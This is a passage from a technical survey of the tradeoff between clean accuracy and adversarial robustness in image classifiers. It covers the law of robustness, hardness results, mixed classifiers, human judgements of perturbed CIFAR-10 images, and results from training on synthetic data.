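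*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that weakening a network's bias toward simple functions made it more robust to four gradient-based attacks. Strengthening the bias could instead improve robustness to an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke prove a general lower bound on the size a model needs to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. If this constant is L, an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can change the output by at most Lε.

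The law concerns n training examples with d input values each, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, and a model f with p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by some margin m, then with high probability

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ (m/σ) · √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors

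A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training examples, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the constant at a fixed size requires about nd parameters, which is 784 times as many for 784-pixel images.

The law rests on three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.
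- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Gaussian clouds and uniform distributions on spheres have this property in high dimensions. The law also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise. Without it, a small model might include a smooth function that fits perfectly.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't be close to +1 on a large share of inputs and close to −1 on another large share, so one of the two outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples have that output as their label, so the function fits them all with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. Among N such functions, one is likely to fit only if ln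 N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of functions with ln N = p, which gives p ≥ nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke also estimate how many parameters a model needs to be robust on real images, though they call these estimates highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If this effective dimension is between 15 and 150, they estimate that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, which is closer to this estimate than to the 60,000 suggested by counting training images.

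"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming that the effective dimension of the data is about a hundredth of the number of input values. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so the paper suggests that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks are too small. But it also cites a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With the paper's count of 14 million images, that gives roughly 0.6 billion parameters, a size that networks trained for robustness had already reached. The prediction for ImageNet therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

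### What the law leaves open

The law doesn't imply a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. It applies only to models that fit the training labels more closely than the noise level, σ², and the best possible predictor has an average squared error of exactly σ². A small, smooth model could therefore make the best possible predictions on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level avoids the law, and they connect this with the early stopping of Rice and colleagues.

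Having enough parameters to fit the training data smoothly doesn't guarantee good predictions on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for n training points with d coordinates each. They build a function with a smooth bump of the right height at each point, which takes n(d + 1) parameters to store the coordinates and labels. The function fits the training set perfectly, but it is zero at any input far from the training points, so it doesn't generalize.

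How the law relates to robust accuracy on new inputs is still largely open. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove one connection. If a model with Lipschitz constant L fits the training set below the noise level by a margin m, then its robust squared error on new data exceeds that on the training data by at least

m − 2Lε√(σ² − m) − L²ε²

This bound is largest for very smooth models. Smoothness keeps the robust training error low, but no model can have an average error below σ² on new data. A larger network that fits noisy labels smoothly will therefore still overfit.

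The original law applies to models that predict numbers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends it to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits noisy labels too closely, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n, so a large average distance again requires about nd parameters. The proof covers finite sets of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of their number. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

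The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and gives a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data, which allows a smooth fit with only about n parameters. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) recovers the full bound under weaker conditions, including inputs that have heavier tails or depend on one another. Peter also cites a result that models built from random features stay non-robust however many parameters they have, while another type of network reaches the law's limit at about nd parameters.

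### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

An accurate and robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a linear classifier solves accurately, and where a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. It proves that any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages needs exponentially many steps to find a robust classifier for this task. Most common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, work this way.

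*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes an earlier, simpler task based on cryptography. The first bit of each input gives the label. The remaining bits are random in one class, and in the other they come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. If an attacker always sets the first bit to 0, a classifier has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which the generator is designed to make infeasible. Someone who knows the generator's secret key can still tell the classes apart, so a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples.

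Degwekar and colleagues describe further tasks in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does. They also prove a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task provides a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and is enough to build secret-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image recognition produced encryption. They therefore suggest that if an efficient robust image classifier exists, it can be learned efficiently, and researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. This is a good reason to doubt that cryptographic hardness explains the tradeoff on photographs. However, their theorem uses a strict definition of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so images could still be hard to learn robustly in a weaker sense.

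### How far robustness moves an unrestricted boundary

If limited complexity causes the tradeoff, allowing every possible classifier should make it small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study this case for two classes and a small budget ε. They prove that, within any bounded region, the distance from the most robust classifier's decision boundary to the Bayes classifier's is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The proof assumes that the classes have continuous probability densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

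The two rates come from weighing errors against exposure to attack. Suppose the robust boundary strays a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary, perhaps by cutting off a corner. The classifier then mislabels more inputs than necessary, at a rate per unit of volume that grows with D. The only benefit is that a straighter boundary leaves fewer inputs within the attacker's reach. Morris and colleagues compare this classifier with one that gives up a ball around the point farthest from the Bayes boundary. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the ball's radius can be only about D, and the extra exposure is of order ε/D. Straying can therefore be worthwhile only while D is below about ε/D, so D is at most of order √ε. Near a smooth boundary, the ball can have a fixed radius, and the limit becomes ε.

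The theorem limits a distance rather than an error rate. With a fixed pair of well-behaved classes and a small budget, the loss of accuracy can be tiny. In Dobriban and colleagues' example with 20% of the data in one class, a budget of 0.1 moves the best boundary by about 0.08 and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. But in the Tsipras task, a typical example is 0.03 in ℓ∞ distance from the averaging classifier's boundary, so moving that boundary by 0.06 could mislabel almost an entire class.

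The bound also weakens in high dimensions because, for a smooth boundary, the constant that multiplies ε grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1, so at the usual budget of ε = 8/255, the number of dimensions times ε is about 96. Unless the remaining constants are very small, the theorem is not useful for CIFAR-10 at this budget.

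Morris and colleagues prove similar bounds for classifiers fitted to a finite sample, but the sample must contain about ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For d = 10 dimensions, a budget of ε = 0.1 and C = 2, that is 10²⁰ examples. Removing the limit on model complexity therefore doesn't solve the shortage of data, and can make it far worse.

### Separate capacity for clean and attacked images

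A network may also lose clean accuracy because it must process clean and attacked images with the same parameters. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) traced part of the loss to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so the mean and variance of a mixed batch suit neither.

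AdvProp gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. In each round, an attack uses this second set to perturb a batch of images. The network then processes the clean batch with the main set and the perturbed batch with the second set, and training lowers the sum of the two losses. Both batches share all other layers. For EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, the extra layers increase the number of parameters by 0.5%, and engineers discard them after training.

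AdvProp, which trains a network on both clean and attacked images, raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was at least 0.6 points for networks larger than the mid-sized B4 and at most 0.4 for smaller ones, as one would expect if learning from both kinds of image takes capacity. Training the smaller B3 only on attacked images lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. AdvProp needs more compute than ordinary training, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy drops severely if training is shortened to use the ordinary amount.

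These results show that learning from attacked images doesn't have to lower clean accuracy, but not that one classifier can be both accurate and robust, because the finished network uses only the normalisation for clean images. Xie and colleagues chose the attack strength, between 1/255 and 4/255, that gave each network the highest clean accuracy.

A classifier meant to withstand attacks doesn't know whether an image is clean, so it needs some way to combine the two kinds of processing. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the output probabilities of a standard network and a robust one:

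mixed output = (1 − α) · standard + α · robust

The method relies on robust networks usually being much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. It always assigns a probability of 1 to the standard network's chosen class. If the two networks disagree, the mixture follows the robust network only when the robust network's probability for its own choice exceeds its probability for the standard network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α.

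With α = 0.6, this threshold is 0.67. Suppose that on a clean image the robust network gives a wrong class 50% and the correct one 30%. Its lead of 0.2 is below the threshold, so the standard network's correct answer is used. Now suppose that on an attacked image the standard network is wrong, while the robust one gives the correct class 90% and the standard network's choice 5%. The lead of 0.85 is above the threshold, so the robust network's answer is used. If α is below one half, the threshold is above 1, so the robust network can never overrule the standard one.

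Bai and colleagues also apply a transformation with three adjustable numbers that widens the robust network's confidence gap between right and wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best robust model without mixing, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. They tested the mixture with AutoAttack and with stronger attacks designed for it.

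The method builds on two earlier ones. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that averaging probabilities works better than averaging the raw scores behind them. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of a standard network under attack. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), a third network, trained to detect attacks, sets the weight α separately for each image.

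Mixing could not help in the Tsipras task. The robust classifier uses only x₁, so it is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, and no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers. The large gain on CIFAR-100 is therefore evidence that much of the clean accuracy lost by current robust networks is recoverable, and that this loss doesn't come from the kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness found in the Tsipras task.

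More recent methods train several specialised networks, called experts, and a gate that weights them for each image. *Divided We Fall* (2025) reports clean accuracy above 90% on two datasets and a smaller drop than ordinary adversarial training causes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) measures the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under all three of its attack types (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). Its mixture of experts reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, against 37.52%. Clean accuracy was also higher on both datasets.

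## Tradeoffs caused by perturbation limits that demand too much

Robust accuracy is a sensible measure only if no change within the perturbation limit alters what an image shows. If an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier is marked wrong for correctly answering "5" and right for still answering "3". More data or a larger model can't remove this conflict, because it comes from how robust accuracy is defined.

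### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number and the true label is its sign. Negative examples make up 80% of the data and are spread evenly from −1.1 to −0.1. Positive examples make up the other 20% and are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The attacker can change the input by up to ε = 0.3, so the gap of 0.2 between the classes is smaller than 2ε = 0.6.

We can find the error that robustness forces by pairing each negative example between −0.5 and −0.1 with the point 0.6 to its right. The attacker can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, so no classifier can be correct on both under attack. A classifier loses the least accuracy by misclassifying the positive members, because they are rarer. They make up 40% of the positive class, or 8% of all examples, so robust accuracy can't exceed 92%.

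A classifier that reaches 92% must protect every negative example, including those at −0.1, which the attacker can move to 0.2. It must therefore label everything up to 0.2 as negative. That mislabels the unaltered positive examples between 0.1 and 0.2, which are 2% of the data. The last column of the table judges each answer by the sign of the perturbed input instead of the original label:

| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Worst-case accuracy by the perturbed input's sign |
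|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 92% | 76% |

The boundary at 0 classifies every possible input correctly, but it has the lowest robust accuracy of the three. If the two classes were equally common, the lowest possible robust error would be 20%, and the boundary at 0 would achieve it. Classes that are too close together therefore always limit robust accuracy, but they lower clean accuracy only if favouring one class near the boundary raises robust accuracy.

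On CIFAR-10, the closest images with different labels are more than 6ε apart, where ε is the usual perturbation limit, so an attacker can't turn one image in the dataset into another with a different label. But a perturbed image can look like a different class without matching any image in the dataset. People have to look at the perturbed images to find out how often this happens.

### Sensitivity and invariance

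*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail within a perturbation limit. In a sensitivity failure, the ordinary adversarial example, the classifier changes its label although the image still shows the same class. In an invariance failure, the perturbation changes the class that people see in the image, but the classifier keeps its old label.

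Protecting a classifier against imperceptible changes can make it miss meaningful ones, because the usual norms don't measure how different two images look to people. In one illustration, replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A limit large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. A classifier that keeps the same label for every change within that limit will therefore mislabel the pineapple, while a smaller limit gives no protection against the noise.

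A distance measure would avoid the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Researchers tested this conflict on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they found the training digit of another class that came closest after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within an ℓ∞ limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Alterations succeeded for 21 of the 100 digits at a limit of 0.3 and for 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at the 0.4 limit, 88% of the alterations succeeded.

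On the 21 digits that people labeled differently after alteration at a budget of 0.3, a standard network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The sample is small, but a second experiment supports the result. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people on the altered digits. Even networks adversarially trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the standard network did.

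Proving that a network is robust doesn't prevent this failure. One network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees a constant label even where the digit has changed.

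These networks still classify ordinary MNIST digits almost perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the dataset and survive changes large enough to alter the true class. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, and an attacker with a perturbation limit of 0.4 can't remove the pattern. A network can use it to recognise an 8, although people wouldn't. This causes few errors on MNIST because the digits are centred and cleaned up, and few have the unusual shapes for which the pattern fails.

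Their tradeoff is therefore between resistance to two kinds of attack, and it may not show up in clean accuracy. This helps explain how Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network could lose only 0.4 points of clean accuracy at a perturbation limit large enough to change which digit some images show.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each digit before adding the perturbation. The rotations and shifts make overly robust features less useful, and the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still agreed with people less often than a standard network did.

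The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel value almost ten times as much as the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that changes of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a printed shower curtain. Neither result shows whether 8/255 is too large.

### Human judgements of attacked CIFAR-10 images

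Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual budget on their best CIFAR-10 network, which had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They saved the 2,629 attacked test images that the network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image, and the three people also rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

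Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence, a requirement meant to exclude lucky guesses. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show something else. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object of the original class.

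Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, because it classified 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 correctly. To estimate human accuracy on the full test set, the researchers assumed that people would label all 7,371 of those attacked images correctly. Adding the average number of the other 2,629 that the three people labeled correctly gives 90.46%. On valid images alone, the estimate is 96.46%.

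By this count, invalid images account for about 28% of the network's robust errors. The 17-point gap between the network and people on valid images must have another cause. The study doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained to keep its label on invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that training attacks produce such images.

Three judges from one research team are too few to give a precise figure, and they knew the purpose of the study. The 727 may also include images that were already hard to recognise. The judges' accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, which implies that they misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. These factors could make the estimate of invalid images too high.

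Other factors make the human estimate too favourable. People might misclassify some of the 7,371 images they never saw. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might find label-changing perturbations for many more images. The set of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an ImageNet study in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on standard ones. As networks improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be on images that no longer show the original class.

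They published some of the attacked images as an online quiz so that others could add judgements. They suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, or designing attacks that can't produce them.

### Letting the correct answer change

A different remedy is to change the definition of robust error, as Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) propose in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. They observe that an image has a probability for each label, and that these probabilities can change gradually from one image to the next. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 60% for one image and 80% for another within the first image's perturbation budget. Under the ordinary definition, the network should output 60% on both because of the first image, and 80% on both because of the second. It cannot fully meet either requirement, so its probabilities end up flatter than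 the true ones.

Let p be the true label probabilities, q the network's probabilities, and D a measure of the difference between them. The two definitions are

Ordinary robust error = E[ max over allowed δ of D(p(x), q(x + δ)) ]

SCORE = E[ max over allowed δ of D(p(x + δ), q(x + δ)) ]

Self-consistent robust error (SCORE) compares the network's output on a perturbed image with the true class probabilities for that same perturbed image. A network that outputs the true probabilities therefore has a SCORE of zero and is as accurate as the Bayes classifier. In a one-dimensional demonstration with known probabilities, training on SCORE nearly recovered them, while ordinary robust training produced a flatter curve.

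Nobody knows the true probabilities for perturbed photographs, so nobody can train on SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues show that if D is a true distance, meaning that it is symmetric and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then

|ordinary robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ ordinary robust error + C

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the ordinary error therefore lowers an upper limit on SCORE. Once the ordinary error falls below C, however, reducing it further raises the lower limit, because the network has become smoother than the truth. They suggest this as one explanation of robust overfitting.

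True distances worked poorly as training losses, so Pang and colleagues replaced the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the network's probabilities and the target. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The wide networks also trained on a million synthetic images that a generative model produced from the original training set.

| Network and method | Clean, usual loss | Robust, usual loss | Clean, squared loss | Robust, squared loss |
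|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.46% | 48.39% | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | 49.14% | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| Wide network, 28 layers | 85.97% | 60.73% | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| Wide network, 70 layers | 86.94% | 63.58% | 88.57% | 63.74% |

Clean accuracy rises by up to 2.3 points without lowering robust accuracy. For the wide networks, the gain depends on the weight β in TRADES as well as the change of loss function. With the squared loss, the 28-layer network averaged 86.64% clean accuracy at β = 6 and 87.89% at β = 4, with almost the same robust accuracy.

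These experiments don't test what happens when a perturbation changes the correct answer. The squared loss still compares every perturbed image with the original label. For testing, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes within the perturbation budget, so they keep the usual measure of robust accuracy. Under that assumption, the Bayes classifier is optimal for both clean and robust accuracy, and neither the conflict in the one-dimensional example above nor the one in the Tsipras task can arise.

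Without that assumption, SCORE can hide a weakness. In the Tsipras task, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 makes the Bayes classifier wrong on over 99% of inputs. Its SCORE is still zero, because its probabilities are correct for the perturbed features as they would occur in clean data. The new definition is appropriate when a perturbation changes what an image shows, but here the attack obscures the true label without changing it, and the definition counts this successful attack as harmless.

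### Limiting the margin

Other methods keep the usual definition but reduce what training demands. An early example, *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), lets the budget differ between images. The method tries to increase each image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, and sets the budget to match that margin. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wang and colleagues, its clean accuracy is 2 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights (85.5% against 83.5%), but its robust accuracy is 12.7 points lower (37.2% against 49.9%).

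Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds examples that pull the boundary back. According to *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, HAT makes each helper example in two steps:

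1. Find an adversarial perturbation δ for a training image x, and record the label that a standard network gives to x + δ.
2. Double the perturbation, and give x + 2δ the recorded label.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the training loss as the TRADES loss plus a term for the helper examples. The network learns to keep its label at x + δ but to change it by the time the input reaches x + 2δ. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the helper can be up to 16/255 from the original.

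The recorded label is usually wrong, because a standard network is easy to fool. Helper examples therefore discourage robustness beyond the budget without marking where an image starts to look like another class to people. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues list 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for HAT with a ResNet-18. Their own run of ordinary adversarial training reached 56.56% and 25.02%, so HAT's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher and its robust accuracy was 1.3 points lower. The two results come from different code, so the comparison is approximate.

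The "Robust Alignment" method of Wang and colleagues instead weakens the training attack on the most fragile images. When they weakened it on all the other images, robustness fell greatly. This suggests that the full perturbation budget is necessary only for the less fragile images.

The method's extra loss term uses two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops. The method attacks both copies, blends the attacked images, and penalises the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies. The network's output can therefore change gradually as an image changes, as long as the label stays the same.

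The gains on harder datasets were small, as they were on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 56.56% to 58.53% and its robust accuracy from 25.02% to 25.65%. With a wide network, clean accuracy stayed at about 59.9% and robust accuracy rose from 27.27% to 27.81%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the wide network gained 1.5 percentage points in clean accuracy and 1.3 in robust accuracy.

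### Asking less of hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified its clean version during training. They trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. Standard training reached about 78% clean accuracy with either set. Adversarial training reached 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy with the easy images, but only 19.92% and 8.68% with the hard ones.

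Hard images therefore contain patterns that help on clean data, but adversarial training can hardly use them. Lee and colleagues argue that the network memorises these images instead. The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images when it trained on them, and about 0% when they were left out of training.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. To avoid this drop in clean accuracy, Lee and colleagues keep the hard images and soften their labels. Their method lowers the target probability for the correct class, normally 1, in proportion to the image's difficulty and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. For example, if the hardest image has a target of 0.8, an image half as difficult has a target of 0.9. The method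 leaves the rest of the loss function unchanged.

They tested a wide network at 8/255 with an attack called A³, so the robust figures aren't directly comparable with AutoAttack results:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.19% | 51.80% | 62.88% | 27.36% |
| With equal softening | 86.96% | 51.99% | 63.02% | 27.67% |
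| With softening by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% | 62.95% | 29.33% |
| TRADES | 85.66% | 54.08% | 60.78% | 28.05% |
| With softening by difficulty | 85.36% | 55.19% | 63.32% | 29.68% |

Softening all labels equally barely helps, so it matters which images receive softer labels. Dropping the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a perturbation limit of 8/255 but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255, as one would expect if the larger limit demands too much of hard images. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people whether the perturbed versions still showed the original class, so the images may be hard only for the network.

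Part of the gain probably comes from reducing robust overfitting. One method designed for that problem trains a network on another network's outputs and averages its weights. In a longer training run, it reached 88.28% clean and 53.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Softening by difficulty reached 86.17% and 53.98%, and adding weight averaging raised these to 87.14% and 55.91%. Standard training gives about 95% clean accuracy, at least 6 points higher than any of these networks.

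## Whether more data and computation close the gap

Changing the labels, the loss or the training attack still leaves robust CIFAR-10 networks at least 6 percentage points below standard networks in clean accuracy. Using more data and computation has made a bigger difference. Since 2021, researchers have trained robust networks on millions of synthetic images from a generative model trained on the original 50,000 images, and both clean and robust accuracy have risen.

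The table shows this progress at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues use the network in the first row as their baseline for training without extra images. RobustBench lists the results from 2021 to 2024, and the 2024 network is Bartoldson and colleagues' best. The last two rows are vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and relate every patch to every other. Wu, Song and colleagues presented the larger one in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, and the smaller one is by Huang and colleagues.

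| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, 34 layers | none | 84.62% | 55.27% | 29.4 |
| Wide network, 70 layers (2021) | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% | 22.6 |
| Wide network, 70 layers (2023) | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 |
| Wide network, 94 layers (2024) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |
| Large transformer (2025) | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 |
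| Base-size transformer (2026) | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% | 23.1 |

The 2025 transformer scores highest on both measures. Neither transformer is in RobustBench, whose CIFAR-10 ranking had no entries newer than 2024 as of April 2026. The ranking lists MeanSparse, a 2024 network, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%.

Clean accuracy in the table rises by 11 points, to about the level of a standard network (RobustBench gives 94.78% for one with 28 layers). Within each robust network, however, robust accuracy is still about 20 points or more below clean accuracy. This gap is the boundary error, the share of images that the network labels correctly until an attacker changes them. It shows that robustness is unsolved, but it isn't evidence of a tradeoff, because a network can fail to become robust without losing any clean accuracy. The gap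 also depends heavily on the budget. At 2/255, the 2026 transformer keeps 91.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 3.4 points below its clean accuracy.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy is wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The top network in RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' large transformer reached 82.45% and 44.07%, a gain of 7.2 points in clean accuracy but only 1.4 in robust accuracy.

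### A flatter tradeoff curve

Wu and colleagues also varied the TRADES weight β, which sets how strongly training penalises a change of output under attack. They trained a base-size transformer with 50 million synthetic images:

| Weight β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% |

In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained without extra images, increasing β from 2 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. Here the same change lowers both, so there is almost no tradeoff over this range and a small β is better.

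The tradeoff must reappear at some β below 2, since β = 0 is standard training, but Wu and colleagues did not test values that low. The flat curve may also be specific to transformers, because the 2023 work on wide networks found the highest robust accuracy at β = 5.

### What standard training reaches with the same resources

For a fair comparison, a robust network trained on 50 million synthetic images should be measured against the same network given the same images and pretraining but trained only for accuracy. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such a result. The best-matched evidence is still the 2020 experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues with 500,000 extra photographs, in which adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

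Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 robust models to a published standard accuracy for the same design, or for a similar one where no figure existed. The table shows how far the robust models fall below their matches on average:

| Task | All matches (points) | Same design only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
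| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, so they overstate the loss for recent ones. Bunzel reports 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the 28-layer wide network with standard training. The 2023 robust version, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 92.44%, a loss of 3.6 points. The loss is only 2.3 points when measured against RobustBench's standard network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy for this design drops from 80.75% to 72.58%.

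Other features of the comparison make the loss look too small. The 70-layer network has no published standard accuracy, so Bunzel uses the 95.34% of a shallower and narrower network, which is lower than the 28-layer network's figure. The smallest loss among exact CIFAR-10 matches at 8/255, 2.18 points, appears to belong to a ResNet-18 that has almost no robustness, with 1.35% robust accuracy. Most of the standard figures also come from training on the original images alone, although extra data improves standard training too.

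The highest standard accuracy that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10, with any design, is 99.50%. The 2025 transformer makes more than eight times as many errors on clean images as that network. This compares the best network of each kind, and the two differ in design and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of robust training either. Together, the figures suggest that robust training at 8/255 still lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a few points, compared with about 8 points in 2017.

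### Why images made from the training set help

The synthetic images in recent work mostly come from diffusion models. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add random noise of varying strength to the real training images, and train a network to remove it, given the class label.
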